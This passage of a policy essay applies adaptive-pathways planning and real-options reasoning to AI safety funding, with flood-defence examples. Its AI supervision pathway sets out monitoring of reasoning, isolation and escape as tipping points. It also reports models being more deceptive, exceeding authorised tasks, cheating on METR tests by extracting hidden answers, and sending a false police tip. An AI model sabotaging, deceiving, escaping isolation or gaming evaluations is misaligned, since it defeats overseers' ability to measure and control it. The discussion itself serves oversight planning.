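Parts of a model already exist. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out how countries racing towards AGI would probably act, and adds shared dangers that could give them a reason to cooperate. The AI Futures Project's models of AI progress can't be used to estimate what a policy to slow development would achieve, because their forecasts assume nobody tries one. An RDM team could run several rival models side by side and look for plans that do acceptably in all of them. This would at least show when a plan depends on one theory of how AI progresses.

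Even in established fields, many organisations cannot afford to build the models RDM requires. AI systems should reduce that cost because they now write software cheaply, but evidence about how governments and companies behave would still be missing. Some RDM researchers have called for a light version, in which experts and the people affected quickly build a rough model together. A funder could apply this by listing the assumptions each plan relies on, asking people who disagree about AI to score the plans in a dozen futures, and looking for what the failures have in common.

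The sample fund's regret table is an exercise of this kind. The numbers for Flexible are probably the most doubtful, because they depend on the fund recognising what is happening and releasing the other half of its money in time.

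## Adaptive pathways: planning a sequence of actions with triggers

The sample fund's Flexible plan holds back half the money until an agreed trigger releases it, so the plan can't work well without a good trigger. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), a planning method from Dutch water management, provides a way to choose one. A DAPP plan is a sequence of actions, with later actions starting only when set conditions are met. The packages of measures in the Colorado River study were simple plans of this kind.

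DAPP planners, like RDM analysts, first ask under what conditions an action would fail. They then ask when those conditions might occur. An engineer can calculate that a sea wall will be high enough until the sea has risen half a metre, even if climate scientists disagree about whether that will happen in 2060 or 2100.

Dutch planners worked in this order because officials had to update their existing plans when the Netherlands got new national climate scenarios in 2006. If planners build a plan around the conditions in which it fails, new scenarios change only its dates. Forecasts of AI change much more often than climate scenarios. The AI Futures Project published three updates between April and November 2026, and an organisation that had tied its plan to the project's dates would have had to reconsider it each time.

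In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) use the term "adaptation tipping point" for the condition under which an action no longer meets its objective. The action's sell-by date is when this happens, and it varies between scenarios. Planners need only a rough estimate of this date, such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest, because they commit only to the first action.

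### The seven steps on an invented river

The method's developers demonstrate it on the Waas, a fictional river modelled on a branch of the Rhine. In dry spells the water is too shallow for cargo ships, and climate change may make such spells more common.

1. **Frame the problem.** The planners describe the system, define success and list the main uncertainties. Low water has stopped ships on the Waas for an average of 29 days a year, and the planners want to bring that below 2% of the year, or about 7 days. The main uncertainty is the climate, so they combine three climate scenarios with ten artificial weather sequences. This gives 30 possible futures for the century after 2000.
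2. **Find out when the present policy fails.** The planners count a policy as failed if it misses the target four years in a row. The Waas already misses the target by a factor of four, so the present policy fails in 2003 under all three climate scenarios.
3. **List other actions and find out when each would fail.** Medium-sized ships, which need less depth than large ones, would solve the problem only until 2004. Small-scale dredging would last much longer, though not nearly as long if summers become very dry. Either small ships or large-scale dredging would meet the target all century in all 30 futures.
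4. **Combine the actions into pathways.** The planners draw a map like that of a metro, in which each action is a line and its tipping point is the terminus. At a transfer station they can change to another line, but they can't travel backwards, because the lines run through time. A scorecard compares the costs, benefits and side effects of nine routes.
5. **Choose the first actions and the later options.** The preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging. It can continue with large-scale dredging, with small ships, or by adding medium-sized ships to the dredging already under way. The planners also choose what to monitor and prepare the later options, for example by finding places to put the dredged soil.
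6. **Carry out the first actions.** Dredging begins, and the later options wait for a signal.
7. **Monitor.** The planners track how often the water runs low. If the next tipping point seems to be approaching, they might require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones.

The planners preferred to start with small-scale dredging because it costs relatively little, postpones the big investments and leaves several ways to continue. Going straight to small ships or large-scale dredging could have met the target for a century, but small ships have large upfront costs, and large-scale dredging would do more than the river needs for decades. Either choice would also be hard to reverse.

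Planners call a quantity they monitor a signpost, and the value that starts the next action a trigger. The trigger must be reached before the tipping point because the next action takes time to prepare. The best signpost is often something other than the objective itself. A flood-defence target may concern a storm so rare that decades pass without one, so planners learn more from a steadier measure such as average sea level. Similarly, a count of failed safety tests might be a good signpost for AI policy, but a count of AI catastrophes would be useless.

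In Haasnoot and colleagues' approach, a trigger can also lead planners to defend the existing plan, adjust it or take advantage of an unexpected opportunity, instead of moving to the next line on the map. If the assumptions behind the plan have clearly failed, the planners reassess all of it.

Computers can help find good pathways, but the result depends on how their users define robustness. In another study of the Waas, researchers searched for combinations of 20 flood-protection measures that kept costs, deaths and damage low across 150 simulated futures. Their score penalised pathways whose results varied much between futures. The search mostly found expensive plans to raise the dikes, which worked very well, and cheap plans that allowed more deaths and damage. None of them contained more than two actions. The researchers thought the score was probably responsible, since it penalised flexible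 plans for costing much less in mild futures, which is part of their appeal.

### London's flood defences

London has followed an adaptive flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. The Thames Barrier (a row of steel gates across the river), smaller barriers, and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring report by the Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier.

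The barrier can reach a tipping point in two ways. It may become too low to keep out the highest storm tides, which the agency expects to happen around 2070. Or the agency may have to close it so often that engineers can no longer maintain it properly. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. By early 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year. Raising the walls upstream postpones the second tipping point, because the agency can then leave the gates open for higher tides.

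The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the end of the century. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, alone or with four areas of marsh to store flood water. It could build a new barrier with a single set of gates at either of two sites downstream. Or it could use two sets of gates, with locks for ships, at either of those sites or the present one. The designs with two sets of gates are too expensive to justify on current projections of sea level, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

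To know when to act, the agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flooding. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The 2021 report found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. When projections change, the agency changes the date by which the walls must reach a given height, but not the height itself.

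The first full update, in 2023, moved several dates forward, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports:

| Action | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
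| Have that option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency moved the decision about the barrier ten years earlier to allow more time for planning and approval before construction, although the date when London will need the result stayed the same. It also raised its estimate of how long it takes to plan the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Both changes came from the agency revising its view of its own lead time, which it could not have learned from a sea-level forecast.

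The 2012 plan favoured upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits for the review, it found much smaller differences between the options, so it kept all of them open and will reassess them by 2030. Under a conventional plan, it might have spent the intervening decade designing one of the two favoured options.

The plan still relies on forecasts. Staff forecast the next high tide to decide whether to close the gates, and the option of storing water in the marshes would work only if flood forecasts became more reliable. London needs accurate forecasts a few hours or days ahead, but it can manage with rough ones for 2070.

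In August 2026, however, the schedule began to look too slow. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Closures were expected to reach the limit of 50 a year by 2035, but the deadline for raising the walls, which is supposed to keep closures below that limit, is 2050. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. The plan's deadline for deciding on it is 2040, but if construction does take 30 years, the government would have to decide by 2030 to have the barrier working in 2060, and should have decided in 2020 to have it by 2050.

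This is a press report of advice to ministers, and the plan's dates have not formally changed. The Environment Agency confirmed that it was "actively assessing" whether to upgrade or replace the barrier. Earlier that month, it had published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page. On a ten-year cycle, the next full update would come in about 2033, too late for a decision by 2030. If the officials are right, the agency will have to depart from its review schedule.

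Nobody can yet tell whether London is better off than it would have been with a fixed plan. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier planning study's warning that watching a single plan over time cannot prove that the method behind it works, unless a competing plan runs in parallel. London cannot make that comparison because it can follow only one plan for the Thames at a time.

### A pathway for supervising AI

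A pathway for AI safety work can use AI capability instead of time as its horizontal axis. Suppose the sample fund supports a team that helps AI companies supervise the AI systems that write their software. In regular tests, the team instructs an AI system to sabotage its work, and the objective is to catch at least 95% of the attempts before they do damage. The table lists four actions in the order the team would probably need them as AI becomes more capable. The details are illustrative.

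| Action | Tipping point | Trigger | Next action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers review the AI's finished work | They catch fewer than 95% of attempts | They catch fewer than 98% | Monitor the AI's written reasoning |
| Other AI systems monitor its written reasoning | The AI can plan sabotage without writing the plan down | It can solve problems half as hard as that without writing anything down | Isolate the AI |
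| The AI runs on isolated computers with few permissions | It can break out of the best isolation available | It breaks out of a version with one layer of protection removed | Stop using and training such models |
| The company stops using and training such models | A rival without these safeguards builds an equally capable model | A rival's model reaches the level at which isolation became necessary | An agreement that binds every company |

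People who expect transformative AI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 could both agree to this plan. They would disagree about when the team will reach each row, but they could start the first row without settling that. If AI progress stalled, the team would stay on its current row and not spend resources on the later ones.

Some actions need preparation long before they are due. An agreement between companies or governments comes last in the table, but it would probably take the longest to prepare, so diplomats and lawyers would need to start work while engineers are still reviewing code by hand. London is similarly securing land for a barrier it may not build.

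The table shows one route, but a full map would have several. A cautious company could go straight from human review to isolation, which would make its AI less useful but wouldn't depend on the AI writing its plans down. The team could also add a fifth action if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's plans from its internal computations. DAPP planners use the term "opportunity tipping point" for the moment when an action becomes feasible or attractive.

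Capability is harder to use as an axis than sea level. The sea has one average height, but an AI system might become good at escaping from isolation before it can plan sabotage silently, which would put the rows in the wrong order. Each trigger therefore needs its own test. Unlike the sea, an AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

The team has to consider how fast AI is improving when it sets its triggers, even though it doesn't need an arrival date. Each trigger leaves a margin of capability before the tipping point, and the speed of progress determines how many months of lead time that margin provides.

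### How company safety frameworks compare

The leading AI companies already have plans with triggers. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of each. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed one of these thresholds. This in effect put the trigger before the tipping point, because the company acted without waiting to confirm that the model was dangerous.

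In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a major release planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

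The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost when a model fails a safety test. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models and had a replacement for the shelved one within about seven weeks. Nobody knows whether the company would have held the model back for a year while a rival sold something better.

The frameworks differ from a full pathway mainly in who controls the triggers. An AI company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and loses money if its model fails them, whereas the Environment Agency does not profit from keeping London's flood walls low. The company can also rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any change and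 to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

State laws have begun to limit this freedom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Under the California law, a company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California still lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company can comply by publishing a lax framework and following it.

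Frameworks also tend to run out of actions where actions matter most. London has seven options for replacing its main defence, and engineers know how to build all of them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reached the highest level of danger, the company was to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Halting is a real action, but the framework had no next step for the case where OpenAI halted and its competitors carried on, which is the situation in the last row of the sample team's table.

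A public authority could write a pathway that applied to every company. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue for something close to this, with binding minimum standards that regulators revise as they learn. They contrast this approach with ordinary legislation, which lawmakers may leave unchanged for five or ten years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and general-purpose models became so important during the negotiations that legislators had to add rules for them. If the models had become important only after the Act passed, much of it might not have applied to them.

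### Lock-in, weakened thresholds and the price of open options

Critics can object that the first action on a pathway may rule out the later ones without anyone noticing. A company that relies on monitoring its AI's written reasoning may let the AI work unsupervised, lay off the engineers who reviewed its code, and promise customers a service it couldn't provide if it isolated the AI. By the time the trigger is reached, switching could be too expensive. Collingridge's account of entrenchment describes the same process.

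DAPP planners reply that drawing the map reveals such dead ends before anyone commits to them, and that they can include the cost of switching when they compare pathways. Including that cost sometimes makes a flexible route look much worse. The result depends on when each tipping point arrives, since a switching cost 30 years away counts for less than one next year. A good forecast is therefore more useful to planners when switching is expensive.

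A more serious objection for AI is that people may weaken a threshold as they approach it. Reuel and Undheim list regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, among the dangers of adaptive governance. Rules that officials can revise quickly give lobbyists more opportunities to influence them. Even in London, where the government cannot control the tide, the limit of 50 closures a year is a judgement that a government short of money could relax.

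Fixing the threshold permanently would create other problems. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Reuel and Undheim point out that better algorithms could produce equally dangerous models with less computing, and that developers might train models to just below the line. Article 51 lets the European Commission amend the figure as technology changes, contrary to their claim that the Act has no provision for updating it.

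London's rule of fixing the heights and moving the dates is a useful compromise. The sample team could similarly keep the 95% standard and revise the tests and triggers that show when it is in danger. The fund could also let the team tighten a trigger immediately but require outside approval and a waiting period before loosening one. A company determined to release a model could still ignore such rules unless a regulator enforced them, but doing so would break a public commitment.

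Keeping options open also costs money. Until the Environment Agency chooses between the options for the barrier, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The possible sites for a new barrier lie within two zones that cover 4 and 7 square kilometres. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, including the cost of securing land. The estimate has risen by about half since 2012, partly because of inflation and because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The agency also has to pay staff to monitor the estuary and revise the plan.

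Real options analysis addresses whether an option is worth the cost of keeping it open, but planners can limit that cost by deciding in advance when to stop. The agency will need land for every option only until it chooses one, which it is due to do by 2040. If AI arrives late, the sample fund loses 20 points by choosing Flexible over Build, partly because half its money stays unspent while it waits for a trigger. It could reduce that loss by setting a date to start spending the reserve on training and new institutes if no trigger has been met.

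## Whether a warning comes early enough to act on

A plan to act once AI reaches a certain level of capability, the trigger, works only if the time between the trigger and the danger is longer than the measurement delay plus the lead time. The measurement delay is how long it takes the people who have to act to learn that AI has reached the trigger. The lead time is how long it takes, once they decide to act, for the action to work. Suppose a government needs three months to learn that AI has reached the trigger and nine months to put a safeguard in place. If AI goes from the trigger to the danger in ten months, the safeguard will be two months late.

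It may already be too late for London to get a warning early enough to replace the Thames Barrier in time. If the barrier reaches its limit of closures by 2035 and a replacement takes 30 years to build, the warning needed to come by about 2005.

### Timely and reliable signals

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how Dutch water planners chose which signals to rely on for the Delta Programme, the national plan against flooding and drought. A signal has to be timely, leaving enough time to prepare and carry out the response, and reliable, with few false alarms or missed warnings. These requirements conflict because planners who wait for more data make fewer mistakes but have less time to respond.

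To find out how long they would have to wait for a signal, analysts simulated many possible weather records, some for the current climate and some for a climate 4°C warmer by 2100. They then checked when a statistical test could tell the two apart, using the usual threshold of a less than 5% probability that a trend that strong would appear by chance. In half of the warmer-climate simulations, the yearly rainfall shortage passed the test between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took until about 2035 to 2045, while the change in sea level would on average be detectable before 2035. These dates assume severe warming, and a milder trend would take longer to detect.

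The choice of signpost therefore matters a great deal, even among signposts that track the same climate. Haasnoot and colleagues found that measures of a cause usually give earlier signals than measures of its effects, because many other things also influence the effects. For example, global average sea level should reveal an acceleration in sea-level rise earlier than measurements along the Dutch coast. But officials find effects more convincing because they are responsible for preventing flood damage. The researchers recommend combining several signposts and correcting for the tendency of related signposts to be wrong together.

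They also require a stronger signal for a more expensive response. A trend that would appear by chance up to 25% of the time is a weak signal, but it may be enough to justify research or preparation. In response to early signs of faster sea-level rise, the Delta Programme commissioned more research but did not change its construction plans. Large flood defences normally need stronger evidence, though if they take 20 to 30 years to build, planners may have to act on a weak signal. When the lead time is long enough and the harm from being late great enough, planners should decide without waiting for any signal.

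Robust decision making can help with reliability, because a description of the futures in which a plan fails can serve as a signal. Low coverage then means many missed alarms, and low density means many false ones. In *Using Robust Decision Making*, Smits (2024) used this method to pick signals for a wastewater plant in New Zealand that will eventually have to move because of flooding. The method did not take timing into account, so a condition could identify nearly every future in which the plant floods and still become visible too late to move the plant.

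### Where to set the trigger

For a capability that grows at a steady rate, simple arithmetic gives the latest safe trigger. Write D for the dangerous level of the capability, d for the number of months it takes to double, and L for the measurement delay plus the lead time. One doubling time before the danger, the capability is at half of D. Two doubling times before, it is at a quarter. L months before the danger, it is at

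trigger level = D · 2^(−L/d)

The table gives the trigger as a share of the dangerous level.

| Delay plus lead time (L) | Doubles every 14 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 74% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 55% | 12.5% (one eighth) | 6.3% (one sixteenth) |
| 24 months | 30% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

An organisation that needs a year to respond can wait until a capability that doubles every 14 months is more than halfway to the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every three months, the organisation has to act at one sixteenth of that level, when the AI may still look harmless. In the earlier example of a team supervising AI systems, one trigger was an AI solving problems half as hard as the dangerous ones without writing anything down. That would give the team one doubling time to respond, which could be 14 months or only three.

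The formula doesn't include the arrival date, but the team does have to know how fast the capability will grow over the next L months, and a mistake about that can leave it too little time to act. If the team needs 12 months and sets its trigger for a 14-month doubling time, but the capability starts doubling every three months, it gets only about 11 weeks. For such a team, a forecast of speed can be more useful than a forecast of the date. Speed is also easier to forecast and check, since forecasters have done fairly well at predicting test scores a year ahead.

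The team needs to know what level is dangerous, and for AI this is often a guess. If the true level is half of what the team assumed, the danger arrives one doubling time earlier than expected. When progress is fast, that is only a few months, but a team with a short warning may need those months to act.

The formula also assumes steady growth. If a capability takes four months to double and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a trigger at one eighth gives just under 11 months of warning instead of 12. If the calculated trigger is below what AI can already do, the team has no reason to keep monitoring for it and should start the response immediately.

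### How fast AI changed in 2026

The best measurement of speed for this purpose comes from a test of how well AI chooses experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 AI models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided what experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI wrote the code for every model. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and kept the best human attempt at each problem. They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

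The most efficient model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the experts. Until December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Given that interval, an organisation that needs a year to respond would have to set its trigger somewhere between about one fifth of the dangerous level and less than one hundredth of it. A more precise estimate of the doubling time would be useful for choosing the trigger.

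When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time in the same experiments and measured only the quality of the final answers, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant sign of acceleration. Someone monitoring only final scores would therefore have missed the change in 2026, when progress in efficiency became more than four times as fast. Efficiency is probably the better warning sign of runaway AI research, because a model that needs half the computing time can run twice as many rounds of experiments on the same chips. Final scores may be more relevant to a danger that depends on the quality of a single result.

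The test probably overstates how good AI is at real research, because the problems came with quick, clear scoring and ran on a single chip. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried, one older and one newer, fell by half or more. The drop was proportionally similar for both, so there is no evidence that AI would improve more slowly on messier problems.

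Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, rose even faster. When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%, although people can solve every game. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in late June, scored 7.8%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that that model's successor scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, though again only on an adapted set-up.

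Suppose an organisation had treated a perfect score as the danger and set its trigger at one sixteenth of that, or about 6%. No leading model was near the trigger in the spring, but GPT-5.6 Sol had passed it by the summer. On the adapted set-up, a perfect score came about ten weeks after that model's introduction. The formula fits a percentage score imperfectly, because the score can't keep doubling. But the example does show that capability can jump with each new model, so AI may go well past a trigger before anyone can test for it.

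The scores also depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in the company's tests, with no change to the model, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long games instead of forgetting their beginnings. A trigger based on such a test has to specify the set-up in advance. Otherwise, people can cite whichever score supports their existing preference for acting or waiting. A safety trigger should usually use the higher score, because someone outside the testing organisation could find the better set-up too.

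### How long it takes to find out

Outside testers often have little time with a new model. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR's larger study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a capability that doubles every three months grows by about 80% in that time. The public learned of the change in experimental efficiency after an even longer delay. Jaffe and Sherburn date it to December 2025 and published their results in October 2026, by which time efficiency had doubled about three times. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can tell a new trend from a single unusual model until several more models have come out.

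Even a completed test can give an unclear result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of programming task it can complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours or 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, so a trigger based on this test would have been unreliable for that model.

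Newer tests have not fully solved the problem. In November, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original set. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

Incidents can also serve as warnings, but only if people notice them. In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. We can't tell from one case how long such delays usually are, but Anthropic was responsible for both the model and the test, so it was better placed than most to notice quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*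 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Governments and funders usually learn of warning signs later than the companies do, and in less detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did so because the information could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate safety concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Governments are less likely to do something expensive in response to a warning that outsiders can't check.

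### What a late warning costs the sample fund

The sample fund's Flexible plan scores 45 points if AI arrives early, because the fund gets a warning and releases its reserve in time. If the warning comes late, the score will be lower. Call it x. With the fund's illustrative probabilities, Flexible's expected score is

0.3 · x + 0.4 × 55 + 0.3 × 60 = 0.3 · x + 40

Build's expected score is 51, so Build becomes the better plan if x falls below about 37, a loss of only about eight of the 45 points. If a late warning would halve the score to 22.5, Flexible is the better plan only if the fund expects a timely warning in at least 63% of the cases in which AI arrives early.

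False alarms can also erase Flexible's lead over Build, which is only 2.5 points overall. There is a 70% chance that AI won't arrive early, so if releasing the reserve too soon lost the fund an average of 3.6 points in the middle and late cases, the lead would disappear even with perfect warning of early arrival. The fund can't fix a late trigger simply by making it more sensitive, since that would produce more false alarms.

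A fund that wants to minimise its largest regret can tolerate much worse warnings. Build's regret is 50 points if AI arrives early, and Flexible's regret would exceed that only if it scored below 10 in the same case. Two funds with the same evidence about warnings could reasonably choose differently if one cares about the average result and the other about avoiding the worst mistake.

### Many warnings or few

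People who expect gradual progress think there will be plenty of warnings. They expect AI to take over some parts of research years before others, and organisations could use the evidence from each step to correct their triggers. METR's updated results offer some support for this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI is still improving exponentially at some tasks but remains weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

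Jaffe and Sherburn found similar gaps. They checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no ideas with a component that was new to the literature. Models were also improving slowly at predicting experimental results. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction until about October 2030. If runaway progress requires either ability, there may be time for several more warnings.

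People who expect a rapid takeoff, in which AI quickly improves itself far beyond human ability, think warnings may be few and close together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws this conclusion from METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. By simple extrapolation, AI might be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

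By this formula, acceleration is very damaging to a plan that relies on triggers, because the triggers must be set much lower. If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month doubling time falls to two months, and the trigger for a response that takes 12 months falls from one eighth of the dangerous level to one sixty-fourth. If AI made ten years of progress in six months, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, a capability that now doubles every four months would double about every six days. An organisation that waited for a signal during such a takeoff could respond only with measures that work within days. To have more time, it would need an indicator that changes before the takeoff begins, such as the efficiency of AI's experiments or the share of AI research done without people.

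When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that improving research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved more than a year and a half earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on their small problems matches progress in real AI research.

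The evidence from 2026 partly supports both views and doesn't settle which is right. There have been many warnings, as gradualists expect, but they have been hard to interpret, and some of the measured changes were too fast for an organisation that needs a year to respond. Even frequent warnings may not lead anyone to act, because when progress comes in many small steps, no single step may seem alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

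An organisation that can't tell which kind of progress to expect can sort its actions by how long they take. If it thinks a warning might come only three months ahead, it can safely postpone an action that takes six weeks, including the time to notice the signal. It has to start a two-year action now or accept that the action may come too late. After the trigger, the sample fund can therefore use its reserve to expand existing teams quickly, but it should not count on the reserve to found an institute.

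## Real options: what it is worth to be able to wait, expand or stop

The sample fund keeps a real option by holding back half its money. A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to start, delay, expand or stop an investment later. The money does no good while the fund waits, and economists compare that loss with the option's value, using mathematics they developed to price options on shares.

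### Why a positive expected return is not enough

Business students usually learn to invest when a project's expected returns, discounted to the present, exceed its cost. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) argues that this rule is wrong for an investment that a firm can postpone but cannot undo. A firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for news that might change its mind, and that lost chance is part of the investment's cost.

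Pindyck's example is a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year for ever, at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. A factory built today has an expected value of $1,100, so the expected profit is $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money, so the ability to wait is worth $86. The firm loses its first year of sales by waiting, but it avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell.

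The firm should build at once rather than wait if the factory costs less than $642 or the chance of a price rise is above 88%. The usual rule also applies if the firm cannot wait, for example because a competitor is about to take a market that has room for only one firm.

Much AI safety spending is hard to undo but can be postponed. A funder can't recover its money from an institute that spent five years on the wrong problem. Pindyck counts even hiring as partly irreversible, because recruiting, training and dismissing people all cost money.

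### When a year's wait pays

Suppose a funder is considering a safety programme that costs 50. It has a 60% chance of working, in which case it is worth 100, and otherwise it is worth nothing. (These numbers are illustrative, like the sample fund's.) The expected net value of acting now is 0.6 × 100 − 50 = 10.

If the funder waits a year, success will be worth only 90, because AI companies will have less time to use the results. If the funder learns during that year whether the programme would work, it pays the 50 only if the programme would succeed, and the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × (90 − 50) = 24. If it learns nothing, it has the same 60% chance of a smaller payoff, and the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 90 − 50 = 4.

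Write c for the chance that the year settles the question. Waiting yields 24c + 4(1 − c), or 4 + 20c, which is more than 10 only if c is above 30%. The result depends heavily on how much a year's delay costs, and that cost is likely to be higher if transformative AI is near:

| Value of success after a year's delay | Chance of learning that justifies waiting |
| --- | --- |
| 95 | Above 15% |
| 90 | Above 30% |
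| 80 | Above 56% |
| 70 | Above 83% |
| 66 | None |

If success would be worth only 80 or 70 after the delay, a funder that has learned nothing by then should drop the programme, because its expected value would be below its cost.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and confusing them can lead to the wrong decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, described what economists now call quasi-option value. It is what someone who has already decided to wait gains from learning, so it is a kind of value of information. In this example, waiting is worth 4 + 20c with the prospect of learning and 4 without it, so the quasi-option value is 20c.

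Real option value, in the sense that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now. In this example, it is (4 + 20c) − 10, or 20c − 6. The two measures differ by 6 points, the value lost by delaying a year if the funder learns nothing.

If c is 20%, the quasi-option value is 4 but the real option value is −2, so the funder should act now. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a delay.

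### Stopping and expanding

A funder can also gain flexibility by paying in instalments. Suppose it funds the same programme in two instalments of 25 and finds out after the first whether the programme will work. It can then stop in the 40% of cases where it won't. Starting now yields 0.6 × (100 − 25) − 25 = 20, twice as much as before. Waiting would be better only if the chance of learning were above 80%, so a funder that can stop a grant halfway has reason to start sooner.

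Another option is to start with a pilot and expand it if it works. A pilot that costs 5 and settles the question within the year yields 24 − 5 = 19. That is better than committing the full 50 at once, and better than waiting unless the chance of learning the answer without one is above 75%.

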